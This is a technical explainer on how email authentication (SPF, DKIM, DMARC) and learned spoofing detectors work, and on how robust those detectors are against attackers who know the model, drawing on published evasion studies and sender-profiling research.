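# Worst-case robustness of spoofed-email detectors against an attacker who knows the model

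## How spoofed email is detected

A spoofed email is one that its stated sender did not send. Spoofing is a common first step in phishing, where an attacker tries to trick the recipient into giving up a password, paying a false invoice or opening a malicious file. To counter spoofing, mail providers check whether the sending server had permission to use the domain in the sender's address (the part after the @). They also run detectors, which are trained classifiers that label each email as legitimate or malicious.

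A detector can do well on ordinary test mail and still fail against an attacker who knows what it measures and how heavily each measurement counts. Such an attacker can search for the change that gets a malicious email through. Worst-case robustness is how well the detector performs when the attacker finds the best allowed change for every email.

### Why anyone can write any From address

Mail travels between servers by SMTP, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, which dates from the 1980s. The sending server first gives an envelope, which contains a return address for error reports and the recipients' addresses. It then sends the message, which has its own header with From, To and Subject lines. Servers route mail by the envelope, but most mail programs show the reader only the addresses in the header. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, acknowledges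 in its draft revision of SMTP (IETF, 2025) that the envelope and header addresses have no inherent relationship and that the protocol has no way to ensure that the originator's identity is real.

Here is the header of an invented spoofed email. Ana works at example.com, Ben works at example.org, and the attacker owns example.net.

| Header line | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| `Return-Path: <news@example.net>` | Ben's server, copying the return address from the envelope |
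| `Received: from host.example.net (192.0.2.10) by mx.example.org; Tue, 3 Mar 2026 09:14:22 +0000` | Ben's server, recording which machine connected and when |
| `From: Ana <ana@example.com>` | The attacker. Ben sees this line |
| `To: Ben <ben@example.org>` | The attacker |
| `Subject: Invoice for March` | The attacker |

The attacker could put Ana's address in the sender field without breaking into anything. Senders also have legitimate reasons to use an address other than their own. An assistant may write on behalf of a manager, or a company may want error reports from a newsletter to go to a separate address. For that reason, the IETF calls efforts to stop users from entering other people's addresses "largely misguided" and leaves authentication to other protocols.

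### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC check

SPF, the Sender Policy Framework, lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send its mail. The owner publishes this list in the DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names. The receiving server looks up the list for the domain in the envelope's return address and checks whether the connecting machine is on it. In the example, that domain is example.net, which the attacker owns. The attacker can list any server there, so SPF passes.

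With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server digitally signs the body and some header lines, including From, and names the domain that takes responsibility for the message. A valid signature proves that nobody altered those parts on the way. The signing domain need not match the one in the From line, so the attacker can produce a valid signature for a different domain, such as example.net. A missing signature is also hard to interpret, because the real sender may not use DKIM.

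DMARC connects these checks to the address that Ben sees. Its current specification, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), requires "alignment", which means that the domain that passed SPF or DKIM must match the domain in the From line. The strict setting requires the two domains to be identical, while the relaxed setting, which nearly all domain owners use, only requires them to belong to the same organization, as news.example.com and example.com do. The invented email passes SPF and DKIM for example.net but has example.com in its From line, so it fails DMARC. The specification joined the IETF's Standards Track on 20 May 2026 (DMARC.org, *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification*, 2026).

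The owner of example.com publishes one of three policies for email that fails the checks. "Reject" means the owner considers the use of the domain invalid, "quarantine" means the owner considers the email suspicious, and "none" means the owner has no preference. The receiving server does not have to follow the policy, partly because some authorized mail also fails the checks.

Many domain owners publish a DMARC record but don't enforce it. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026), in *From Matrix to Metrics*, scanned 100,000 of the most popular domains every day from April to December 2025. The share with a DMARC record rose from 55.6% to 58.4%. In April, 51.2% of the valid records gave recipients no protection, because the owner had set the policy to "none" for the domain or its subdomains, or had applied a stricter policy to zero percent of the mail. That left about 26% of all the domains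 with a policy under which a cooperating server would quarantine or refuse every forged email. The share with the setup the researchers recommend, full rejection plus reports to the owner, grew from 13.1% to 14.8%.

Other counts are similar. Berezin, writing on the RIPE Labs site in 2026, found 458,467 domains with a DMARC record, of which 46.9% enforced it, down 0.44 percentage points in thirty days. Chenard, in *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*, reports that two in five domains had no DMARC policy.

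The large mail providers' rules are part of the explanation. Google and Yahoo began requiring DMARC records in 2024 from anyone sending 5,000 or more emails a day to their users, and Microsoft followed in May 2025, but a policy of "none" satisfies all three. Starting with "none" also makes sense because an owner who switches straight to "reject" with a misconfigured server will see legitimate mail refused. Länge and colleagues therefore advise collecting reports first and tightening the policy later. Most owners do not seem to tighten it quickly. Of the 19,625 domains that collected reports without protecting recipients in April 2025, about 11% had moved to full quarantine or rejection while still collecting reports by December.

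Universal enforcement of DMARC would still leave gaps. According to Herr and Levine, DMARC covers only forgeries of an exact domain. An attacker can register examp1e.com, with a digit in place of the letter l, publish valid SPF, DKIM and DMARC records for it, and pass every check. An attacker can also pass by putting Ana's name in front of an unrelated address, since DMARC does not cover the display name. Hijacked accounts are a worse problem, because an attacker with Ana's password sends from example.com's own servers and passes all the checks. The checks authenticate only the domain, not the person or the part of the address before the @.

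### Three families of learned detector

Learned detectors have to work in these gaps, and one family of them reads the email's text. These detectors look for the wording of a fraud, either by counting words or by running the email through a neural network, lately often a language model. *XAI for Improving the Security of ML-based Spoofing Email Detectors* (Imam, 2025) reviewed eleven studies from 2020 to 2024 and sorted the detectors mainly by whether they read content or headers. One of the content-based systems combined several classifiers and reached 96% accuracy. The text is useful evidence because the attacker has to ask for something, but the attacker also chooses every word and can make a false request for payment read exactly like a real one.

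Another family of detectors reads an email's headers and structure and mostly ignores its wording. In *Reading Between The Lines*, Gascon, Ullrich and colleagues list traits these detectors can use, including the order of the From, To and Subject lines, the length at which a mail program breaks the lines of an encoded attachment, and the servers the email passed through and their time zones. Some of these are hard to fake. An attacker can insert false Received lines before sending, but cannot remove or change the ones that later servers add. One header-based system in Imam's review, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), has a reported score of 98%.

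The remaining family of detectors compares an email with the claimed sender's past mail. These detectors can use text or headers, so they overlap with the other families, but they check whether the email looks like Ana's rather than whether it looks like fraud. Imam describes a system that learned individual writing styles, partly from the Enron archive (the public mail of a bankrupt energy company), and reached 99% accuracy. Gascon and colleagues built one based on each sender's structural habits. In principle, this family is the best suited to detecting a hijacked account, at least when the intruder writes differently from the owner.

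It needs past emails from the sender, though, and these are scarce. Gascon and colleagues cite an earlier method that required at least 1,000 emails per sender, and two writing-style studies that covered 6 and 215 senders. The first email from a look-alike domain has no past mail to be compared with. Anyone who obtains text written by the real sender can also try to imitate it.

A mail provider can combine all of this evidence in one decision. Herr and Levine note that receivers commonly use the DMARC result as one input among several.

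### From an email to a score

A detector first turns an email into numbers by measuring its features, which are properties such as the words it contains, the order of its headers or its delivery path. The list of these measurements for one email is its feature vector. Gascon and colleagues use the simplest version, which has one position for every feature that occurs anywhere in their data. Each position is 1 if the email has that feature and 0 if it does not. Their 760,603 emails produced 617,960 features, but an average email had 69 of them, so almost every position in its vector was zero.

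A linear detector then multiplies each feature by a weight that it learned in training, and adds the results to a constant:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here each x is a feature, each w is its weight, and b is the constant. The detector flags the email if the score is above a threshold. The toy detector below has four features, made-up weights, and b = −1.

| Feature | Weight | Spoofed invoice | Ana's real invoice | Ana's newsletter |
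|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope and From domains differ | +2.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Subject mentions an invoice | +0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Replies to an earlier email | −1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Header order matches Ana's past mail | −2.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **1.5** | **−4.0** | **1.0** |

With the threshold at 0, the detector flags the spoofed invoice and passes the real one. It also flags the newsletter, which Ana sent through an outside mailing company. Raising the threshold to 1.2 lets the newsletter through and still catches the spoofed invoice. But a spoofed email with a blander subject line would also score 1.0, and would now get through. A neural network replaces the weighted sum with a much longer calculation, but it normally still produces a score that is compared with a threshold, so whoever sets the threshold has to make the same trade-off between flagging real emails and missing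 spoofed ones.

### Why a false-positive rate of 1% is unusable

The detector's threshold sets a trade-off between two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of malicious emails that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate emails that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it.

A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag about 100 emails in a mailbox of 10,000 legitimate ones, a size not far from the average of 8,267 emails per mailbox in the data of Gascon and colleagues. Suppose that 10 spoofed emails also arrive and that the detector catches 9 of them at every threshold. This assumption is generous, because a stricter threshold usually catches fewer spoofed emails.

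| False-positive rate | Legitimate emails flagged | Spoofed emails flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 9 | 90% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, eleven of every twelve warnings are wrong. If the detector deletes what it flags, Ben loses a hundred real emails along with nine spoofed ones. If it only warns him, he will soon stop reading the warnings. Legitimate mail outnumbers spoofed mail a thousand to one here, so even a tiny error rate on legitimate mail produces far more false warnings than correct ones. A true-positive rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate that accompanies it.

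Accuracy, the share of all emails that the detector classifies correctly, hides the problem. In this mailbox of 10,010 emails, a detector that never flags anything misses all 10 spoofed ones but is still 99.9% accurate. Most of the studies in Imam's review report accuracy as their main result, which makes it hard to tell how their detectors would perform in a real inbox.

### Evasion, poisoning and the worst case

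An attacker can target either the x values or the weights in the scoring formula. In evasion, the weights are fixed, and the attacker changes the malicious email, and so its x values, until the score drops below the threshold. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the detector learns bad weights, for example by adding spoofed emails labeled "legitimate". Evasion has to succeed again for each email. Successful poisoning can help every later malicious email, but it requires a way to influence the training data.

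Either attack breaks the assumption behind an ordinary test, which is that future mail will resemble the test emails. That test measures average accuracy on a fixed collection of emails, whose authors mostly wrote them without this particular detector in mind. To measure worst-case robustness against evasion, the tester takes each malicious email together with every version of it that the attacker could produce within a stated limit. The email counts as caught only if the detector flags all of them, because the attacker needs only one version to get through.

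A detector's worst-case count can be far lower than its count on unmodified emails. If a detector flags 95 of 100 malicious emails as they stand, but 60 of those 95 have a permitted variant that scores below the threshold, its worst-case count is 35. This count depends as much on the limit placed on the attacker as on the detector, because a looser limit permits more variants, which can lower the count but never raise it. Imam found that most existing studies of learned spoofing detectors had not designed for this kind of attacker.

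## What a fully informed attacker knows

The number of malicious emails a detector catches in the worst case depends on the attacker. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, the three properties Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) use to describe an attacker in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*.

The attacker's goal might be to get one false invoice to Ben, or to get as many of a million emails delivered as possible. Biggio and colleagues also allow for attackers who want to make a filter block legitimate mail or to extract private information from the filter. Capability covers whether the attacker can touch the training data, how many emails they can alter, and which features they can change and by how much. An attacker can have knowledge without the matching capability. Ben's own server writes the last Received line, so an attacker who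 knows exactly how much that line affects the detector's decision still can't edit it.

In Biggio and colleagues' test of spam filters, the attacker wants as much spam as possible to pass and knows the filter's features, weights and threshold. The attacker can insert or disguise up to a fixed number of words in each spam email, but can't change the training data or legitimate mail.

### What each piece of knowledge is worth

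Biggio and colleagues list five things an attacker might know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm together with the type of classifier, the weights and other parameters, and whatever feedback the classifier gives. It helps to separate the algorithm from the architecture (the form of the calculation that turns features into a score), and the weights from the threshold. For the toy detector with four features, the pieces would be these:

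| Known item | In the toy detector | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Features | The four measured properties | Leave everything else in the email alone |
| Training data | The labeled emails behind the weights | Train a similar detector, or look for kinds of mail that the data lacks |
| Learning algorithm | The procedure that produced the weights | Repeat the training, or predict how extra emails would shift the weights |
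| Architecture | A weighted sum | Choose a suitable search method |
| Weights | +2.0, +0.5, −1.5, −2.0, and b = −1 | Compute any email's score in private and rank possible changes |
| Threshold | 0 | Tell when the email has changed enough |

The spoofed invoice scored 1.5. An attacker who knows only the features has four things to try and doesn't know which matters most. An attacker who also knows the weights can work out that matching Ana's usual header order would lower the score to −0.5, while taking the invoice out of the subject line would lower it only to 1.0. Knowing the threshold tells the attacker how far the score has to fall. If the provider has raised the threshold to 1.2, changing the subject line is enough.

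An attacker doesn't need to know everything about a filter to evade it. In their spam test, Biggio and colleagues treat the training data and feedback as irrelevant because the attacker could already compute every score. Knowing the scores was enough to get all the test spam past every filter they tried, after changing 30 to 50 words per email.

It is less clear whether an attacker can work out the weights from everything else. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) treats an attacker as having perfect knowledge of a classifier if the attacker knows its features, type, learning algorithm, training settings and training data. This is about right for a simple linear detector, because repeating the training gives nearly the same weights. Neural networks usually start training from random weights, so repeating the training gives different weights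 each time.

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, measured how much an attacker gains from knowing a model's exact weights. They attacked Magika, a neural network that identifies file types, which Gmail used to send attachments to the right malware scanner. When they used the real weights, they fooled Magika on 90% of files by changing ten bytes. When they planned the attack on a copy whose training had started from different random numbers, it worked 35% of the time. An attacker can regain much of the lost success rate by training several copies and looking for changes that fool all of them.

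### White, gray and black boxes

A white-box attacker knows the detector's features, training data, architecture and weights. A black-box attacker can at most submit emails and observe the detector's outputs. A gray-box attacker knows more than a black-box attacker but less than a white-box attacker.

Researchers use labels such as "white box" so loosely that some results can't be compared. Miller and colleagues reserve the term for an attacker who also knows about any defense added on top of the classifier. *Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors* (Apruzzese and Subrahmanian, 2022), a study of classifiers of phishing websites, places attackers on a scale by the percentage of features they know. Its white-box attacker knows 100% of the features, and the scale ignores whether the attacker knows the model's weights.

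"Black box" covers an even wider range of attackers. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), the black-box attacker knows what type of features a malware classifier uses and gets a score back for every file submitted. A score is much more useful than a yes-or-no verdict, because the attacker can see whether a change helped even when the file is still flagged. Nasr and colleagues' black-box attacker can't see the production weights, the exact training data or the random choices made in training, but has the architecture, the training code and plenty of similar data. Many people would call that attacker well informed. A claim that a detector resists black-box attacks therefore means little without a description of what the attacker knew and could observe.

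### Knowing the detector and knowing the sender

All of these definitions concern the detector. Someone who impersonates Ana may also know a lot about Ana, which is a separate matter.

The toy detector gives a weight of −2.0 to a header order that matches Ana's past mail. An attacker who steals the weights learns that matching the order is the most valuable change available, but not what the order is. To find that out, they need an email from Ana. Her suppliers, former colleagues and fellow members of mailing lists all have some, complete with headers, and most of them don't know what software Ben's provider runs. If one of them uses the emails to imitate her, that is a known-sender attack, which requires no knowledge of the detector.

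Which kind of knowledge matters more depends on the detector. If it looks for the wording of a fraud, knowing the weights helps an attacker a lot, while Ana's old emails are of limited use. If it compares each email with the sender's habits, an attacker with a good sample of Ana's mail may do well by copying every habit the sample shows, without knowing which ones the detector checks.

An attacker who takes the whole system also gets a description of Ana's habits if the detector stores a profile of her or if her mail is in its training data. Someone who downloads the same software from a public site doesn't get the profile, because Ben's provider built the profile from mail that never left its servers.

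### How detectors leak

Biggio and colleagues name SpamAssassin, Bogofilter and SpamBayes as real spam filters that use the kind of word-based classifier they tested. All three are open source, so an attacker can read their code. An attacker who downloads SpamAssassin also gets its rules and default scores. Bogofilter and SpamBayes learn from each user's own mail, so their code reveals the features and the algorithm but not the weights learned for a particular user.

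If a company runs a classifier on users' devices, anyone can get a copy, even if the code is closed. Google ran a phishing classifier in Chrome to score web pages that weren't yet on its blacklist. Liang, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, reverse-engineered it with a debugger and read the weights of all 2,130 scoring rules from the computer's memory. The classifier was a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum like the toy detector's and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. Chrome showed a warning at 0.5 or above.

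Google had disguised the 1,009 features used in those rules with a cryptographic hash, which turns text into a code that is impractical to reverse. But anyone can hash a guess and check whether the codes match. The team hashed lists of web addresses, phrases in seven languages and short combinations of letters, and identified 815 of the features. This revealed 1,807 of the rules (84.8%) in full and parts of another 196.

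They then tried to get 100 real phishing pages past the classifier, first by adding features that lowered the score and then by removing ones that raised it. Both methods worked on all 100 pages. Inserting six terms into a fake bank login page lowered its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784.

An attacker who has a network's weights can calculate its gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would move the score. The calculation works whether or not anyone understands the network's internal features. Liang and colleagues suggested that neural networks would be safer on users' devices because nobody can say what those features mean, but the attack on Magika suggests this was optimistic.

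Magika's weights were public because Google had released the model as open source. Nasr and colleagues suspected that Gmail ran the same version, and confirmed it by sending files through Gmail with Google's permission. On seven common file formats, changing 13 bytes fooled the model 90% of the time and left the files working. The team also got a malicious PDF delivered to their own account, although Gmail's other checks restricted which files they could use. Google has since deployed a hardened version whose weights differ from the public ones.

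The "Proof Pudding" case involved a commercial system that scored email, whereas Magika and the Chrome filter classified files and web pages. Pearce and Landers's *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019) provides code for copying the scoring model of Proofpoint, an email security company. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, records the steps. Pearce and Landers found that Proofpoint's product left its model's scores in email headers. They sent many emails through the system, collected the scores and trained a small neural network to predict them from the words in each email. They then searched this surrogate model for words that raised or lowered the score, and used what they learned to write malicious emails that the real system scored favorably. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) is the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database.

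In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint disputed how much this mattered. It said the copied number was an interim score that the product didn't use directly to block spam. The company updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also had a newer engine that scored mail separately for each recipient. It rated the flaw's severity low (3.7) and told customers how to keep the scores out of bounce messages, the automatic replies to mail for nonexistent addresses.

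MITRE ATLAS counts Proofpoint's system as bypassed. That seems too strong if Proofpoint's description is right, because an email can get a better interim score without reaching an inbox. But Proofpoint didn't deny that outsiders could build a useful copy of its model, which they had done without breaking into anything.

### Is a fully informed attacker realistic?

The standard argument for testing against a white-box attacker comes from cryptography. The nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) cites this principle and adds that attackers can often read a detector's code, infer how it works or steal it. Biggio and colleagues likewise recommend assuming that little will stay secret. A designer who assumes this has to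 find weaknesses before deployment, and attackers then need more time and skill to find new ones.

Assuming a fully informed attacker also makes a good result apply more widely, because knowledge never takes options away from an attacker. If a detector flags every version of an email that an attacker can produce, it does so whatever the attacker knows. A good result against a fully informed attacker therefore holds for less informed ones with the same capabilities, but one obtained against an ignorant attacker may no longer hold if information about the detector leaks.

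The comparison with ciphers is imperfect because a detector has no obvious key. A cipher's key is random and easy to replace, and an almost-correct guess is useless. A detector's weights come from data that often resembles what anyone can collect, and the 35% result from Nasr and colleagues shows that an almost-correct copy is quite useful to an attacker. If anything, this makes secrecy less reliable for detectors than for ciphers. Secrecy still offers some protection, since a well-equipped attacker without the production weights had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time against the hardened Magika.

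Miller and colleagues object that full white-box knowledge implies an insider. They accept that an attacker may know the classifier, or can learn enough about it by submitting inputs, but they doubt that the attacker also knows about a separate alarm that the defender has added to spot tampered inputs. An outsider may have no way to query such an alarm, and a defender can switch between several at random. Someone who knows both the classifier and the alarm probably has help from inside the organization, and in their view a defender should meet that threat by combining the alarm with measures against insiders, such as access controls and staff monitoring. They would rather test against an attacker who knows the classifier but not the alarm.

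In the image-recognition experiments that Miller and colleagues describe, at most about 13% of attacks both fooled the classifier and avoided the alarm when the attacker didn't know about the alarm, but about 25% did when the attacker had full knowledge.

Apruzzese and Subrahmanian similarly write that an attacker who has already broken into a company's network far enough to learn a phishing detector's inner workings "would not need to phish employees of the enterprise".

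The leaks are a partial answer to this, because nobody needed an insider to download Magika, debug Chrome or read Proofpoint's headers. The argument about company networks also holds only if the break-in and the phishing have the same target. A large mail provider or security vendor protects many organizations with related software, so what an attacker learns from one customer's copy could help against all the others. Miller and colleagues' case for a secret alarm is more convincing, since none of these leaks exposed one, though it would be weaker for an alarm that shipped inside a browser or mail program.

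The other main objection is about cost. *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) cites real-world evidence that attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems. *Multi-SpacePhish* (Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti, 2024) applies the reasoning to phishing websites. Phishing is cheap and most attempts fail, and even a page that escapes detection still has to fool its visitor. Complete knowledge of a security system is expensive, so most phishers would do better to spend the money elsewhere, and on this view worst cases are exceptions. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument for network intrusion detectors, and adds that most defenses against gradient-based attacks cost a lot for little return.

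Yuan and colleagues tested easier, more realistic attacks on 18 phishing-website classifiers. These attacks reduced performance by 3% to 10%, and some classifiers were unaffected. When they combined changes to the website with changes to the features inside the classifier's own processing, which would take internal access, a detection rate of 95% fell to zero. A defender who planned only for an attacker with internal access might add protection that few phishers would ever test. That protection could also do harm if it raised false positives, since Yuan and colleagues consider even a one-point rise damaging.

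Nasr and colleagues agree that documented attacks with gradients are very rare. They say this is because such attacks are seldom the easiest way to reach the goal. They chose Magika because a gradient attack could be the easiest way there. Fooling the file-type model took a few bytes, while hiding malicious behavior from a specialized scanner normally takes laborious work. The lack of documented cases is also weaker evidence than it seems, because defenders mostly study the attacks they catch, and a delivered email doesn't show how its author arrived at the wording.

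Whether a detector is worth studying also depends on the number of targets. Liang and colleagues had to reverse-engineer Chrome's classifier only once, and what they learned applied to a browser with more than a billion users. That work would be a waste for someone who sends a few hundred crude phishing emails, but it might be worthwhile for someone who sells evasion as a service or wants one company to pay a very large invoice. Even then, the attacker would consider the alternatives, and stealing Ana's password is often easier than studying Ben's detector.

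## Detectors that learn each sender's habits

An attacker can put Ana's address in the From line without knowing anything else about her emails. The rest of the forged email will usually differ from what Ana sends, so some detectors compare each email with the claimed sender's past mail.

In 2018, Gascon and colleagues published the main test of detectors that learn each sender's habits. Their detector runs on the recipient's side and learns from the emails already in the recipient's mailbox, but ignores their wording.

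### What the detector measures

The detector uses 46 types of feature, which fall into three groups.

| Group | Feature types | Source of the traits | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | 13 | The person writing | Kinds of attachment, use of the CC line, share of quoted text in a reply |
| Composition | 22 | The mail program and its settings | Order of header lines, line length of encoded attachments, format of the message's ID |
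| Transport | 11 | The servers that carry the email | Number of Received lines, sequence of time zones, result of the DKIM check |

One type can produce many features. For instance, the order of two header lines is a single type, but "From comes before Date" and "Date comes before From" are separate features. This is how 46 types produce 617,960 yes-or-no features. The distance between two emails is the number of features found in only one of them.

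Before testing any attacks, Gascon and colleagues checked whether senders differ enough for such a detector to work. They averaged each sender's emails and compared the averages within each mailbox. Most senders were more than 40 features apart, a large difference given that a typical email has 69.

### How the detector reaches a verdict

The detector predicts which of Ben's correspondents sent the email and raises an alarm if the prediction doesn't match the From address. The average mailbox in the study had 279 possible senders.

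Gascon and colleagues tried two classifiers. The first, a nearest-neighbor classifier, stores every past email with its sender. When a new email arrives, it finds the most similar stored emails (ten in the main test) and predicts the most common sender among them. If an email is supposedly from Ana but seven of its ten nearest neighbors came from Carl, the classifier predicts Carl and the detector flags the email. This method can work with a single past email from a sender, but it is slow in a large mailbox because it compares each new email with all the old ones.

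The second classifier is a support vector machine, or SVM. For each sender it learns a weighted sum like the toy detector's, with weights that separate that sender's emails from everyone else's by the widest possible margin. It scores a new email for each sender and picks the sender with the highest score. The SVM needed at least five emails from a sender, which restricted it to 46% of the data, so the two classifiers' results cover slightly different groups of people.

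Under this rule, a spoofed email only has to look more like Ana's emails than like any other correspondent's, so how well the detector protects Ana's name depends partly on who else writes to Ben.

### Three attackers

The data came from 92 mailboxes at twelve domains and contained 760,603 emails from 17,381 senders, each of whom had sent at least two. Gascon and colleagues trained the classifiers on older mail and tested them on newer mail. To simulate attacks, they took real emails and changed the sender or recipient:

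- **Blind spoofing.** The attacker knows nothing about Ana's emails. The test used random emails sent to people outside Ben's domain and relabeled them as Ana's.
- **Known domain.** The attacker has emails from one of Ana's colleagues. The test used colleagues' emails to other people, relabeled as Ana's.
- **Known sender.** The attacker has emails from Ana herself. The test used emails that Ana had sent to other people and treated them as fakes addressed to Ben.

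They also adjusted the traits that the recipient's server adds, which would otherwise have revealed the fakes. The table shows the share of fakes that each classifier caught at two false-positive rates.

| Scenario | Nearest neighbor, 0.01% | SVM, 0.01% | Nearest neighbor, 10% | SVM, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind spoofing | 90.9% | 92.4% | 91.9% | 92.9% |
| Known domain | 72.7% | 78.1% | 78.4% | 84.1% |
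| Known sender | 48.1% | 30.1% | 53.2% | 33.9% |

Catching nine in ten blind spoofs at a false-positive rate of 0.01% is a good result. But an attacker who has an email from one of Ana's colleagues can get more than a fifth of the fakes through, and one who has Ana's own emails gets past either classifier more than half the time.

Accepting more false alarms barely improves detection. Raising the false-positive rate from 0.01% to 10% would flag 1,000 of Ben's 10,000 legitimate emails instead of one, but the nearest-neighbor classifier would catch only five more known-sender fakes in every hundred. Gascon and colleagues' own figures therefore give little support to their suggestion to run the detector at a higher false-positive rate where known-sender attacks are a serious risk.

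### Why more training mail made the last case worse

Gascon and colleagues found that training on more emails per sender made the detector worse in the known-sender scenario, although more training data usually improves a classifier. They measured performance by the area under the curve, which is the chance that the detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real email. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. In the blind-spoofing and known-domain scenarios, the area was above 0.85 with only a few emails per sender, and it stayed level or rose as they added more.

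Their explanation is that a larger sample of someone's mail is also more varied. Ana's first ten emails to Ben might all come from her office computer. After several hundred, she has also written from her phone, traveled, and updated her mail program, and the detector has learned to accept all of it as hers. A stranger's email is still far from anything she has sent, but a copy of one of her emails, which was already close, is now more likely to fall inside the range the detector accepts.

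One proposed defense is to retrain the detector more often on a smaller sample of each sender's latest mail. This should narrow the range of emails it accepts as that sender's, but would presumably cause more false alarms whenever a sender's habits change.

### Why the delivery route is hardest to fake

The SVM's weights show that it relied more on transport features than on behavior or composition features. Transport features are also the hardest to forge. An attacker who has one of Ana's emails can copy its header order and attachment format exactly, but can't alter the Received lines that later servers add. To reproduce Ana's route, the attacker has to get the email into her organization's servers or connect directly to Ben's server with a forged history of the earlier stops.

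Gascon and colleagues accept that an attacker who manages this would beat their detector. The only remaining signs of spoofing might be small inconsistencies between the IP addresses and the server names, which are too few to distinguish the email from Ana's profile.

Other researchers assume that the attacker can't alter the route. Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PhishSigma++*, describe a detector that looks for contradictions within a single email, such as a brand name that doesn't fit the sender's domain. They assume that the attacker can't modify Received lines added by relays, and they exclude more adaptive header forgery from their tests. The assumption is reasonable for an outsider, but the tests don't show how well the detector would work against an attacker who forges the headers they do control to evade it.

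An attacker who hijacks Ana's account doesn't have this problem, because email sent from her account takes its usual route. Gascon and colleagues say that infrastructure features can't detect a hacked account. The detector would have to rely on her behavior and, if the intruder uses a different mail program, on composition.

The detector did best against blind spoofing, the scenario where other defenses have since improved the most. Only 4.3% of the emails in the 2018 data had DKIM signatures, and DMARC has spread since then. If Ana's domain now enforces DMARC and Ben's server respects the policy, a blind spoof of her exact address will fail without a learned detector, so the detector's success in that scenario matters less.

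### What RAIDER's 62% means

In *RAIDER*, Evans, Abuadbba and colleagues (2021) tried to improve on this design by letting software choose the features from all the fields in the email headers. A reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error, adds features one at a time to a nearest-neighbor classifier, keeps a running average of how each one changes the accuracy, and then selects the ones that helped. This cut the size of the feature vectors by 55% compared with hand-built features.

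They tested RAIDER in the same three scenarios, with 1,201 legitimate emails and 1,201 fakes made from public email collections. For comparison, they built their own nearest-neighbor version of the 2018 detector, using only some of its feature types.

| Scenario | RAIDER's accuracy | Accuracy with hand-built features |
|---|---|---|
| Blind spoofing | 94% | 90% |
| Known domain | 83% | 83% |
| Known sender | 62% | 62% |

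Since half the test emails were fake, tossing a coin would give an accuracy of 50%. RAIDER classified about 1,489 of the 2,402 emails correctly in the known-sender test, and a coin would get about 1,201. On a half-and-half test set, accuracy depends on the two error rates like this:

accuracy = (true-positive rate + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

An accuracy of 62% therefore means that the true-positive rate was 24 percentage points higher than the false-positive rate. Evans and colleagues report that RAIDER caught more than half of the known-sender fakes, so it must also have flagged roughly a quarter or more of the legitimate emails. In Ben's mailbox, that would be at least 2,500 false alarms per 10,000 emails. These results aren't comparable with the 48.1% from 2018, which was the true-positive rate when the detector raised one false alarm per 10,000 emails.

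They also report that the hand-built features caught fewer than 20% of the known-sender fakes, which is inconsistent with an accuracy of 62%. A detector that catches so few fakes can't exceed 60% accuracy on this test set, even if it never flags a legitimate email. At least one of the two figures must be wrong or come from a different test.

RAIDER detected known-sender attacks with 49% accuracy when its agent had chosen features using blind-spoofing attacks, and 62% when it had chosen them using known-sender attacks. The improvement reported in the abstract is between these two sets of features, not over earlier detectors. This shows that features chosen for one attack can be useless against another, since 49% is no better than random guessing. But to choose new features, the system needs examples of the new attack, and a mail provider may not have any until some of those emails have reached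 people.

### Relabeled emails are not the worst case

Nobody in either study tried to beat the detector. The fakes were ordinary emails, written by people who didn't know a detector would later judge whether they looked like Ana's. An attacker who knows the model would run it privately and keep changing the email until it predicted Ana as the sender. There are efficient ways to search for the smallest such change. A worst-case test would cover every version the attacker could have produced, but these studies tested only one version of each email.

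Having more versions to choose from helps the attacker, even without editing them. Suppose an attacker has three of Ana's emails to use as templates, and the detector has a 48.1% chance of flagging each. If those chances were independent, the detector would flag all three only 11% of the time. Otherwise, an attacker with a copy of the detector could find one that gets through before sending anything. The chances probably aren't independent, because some people are easier to imitate than others, so the real figure would be higher than 11%, but still lower than 48.1% unless the three templates always succeeded or failed together.

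Gascon and colleagues also tested fakes that each had a random percentage of the real sender's traits. An attacker who knew the SVM's weights would instead start with the traits that count most.

The relabeled known-sender fakes really had come from Ana, so they carried genuine traces of her servers. An outsider can read those traces in an old email but can't make her servers add them to a new one. The test therefore gave the attacker more control over the delivery route than most attackers have, but less skill at everything else.

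Against an attacker who can reproduce Ana's emails completely, including the route, the nearest-neighbor classifier would catch at most 48.1% in the worst case. Neither study measured the worst case for an attacker who can't control the route, which could be better or worse than 48.1%.

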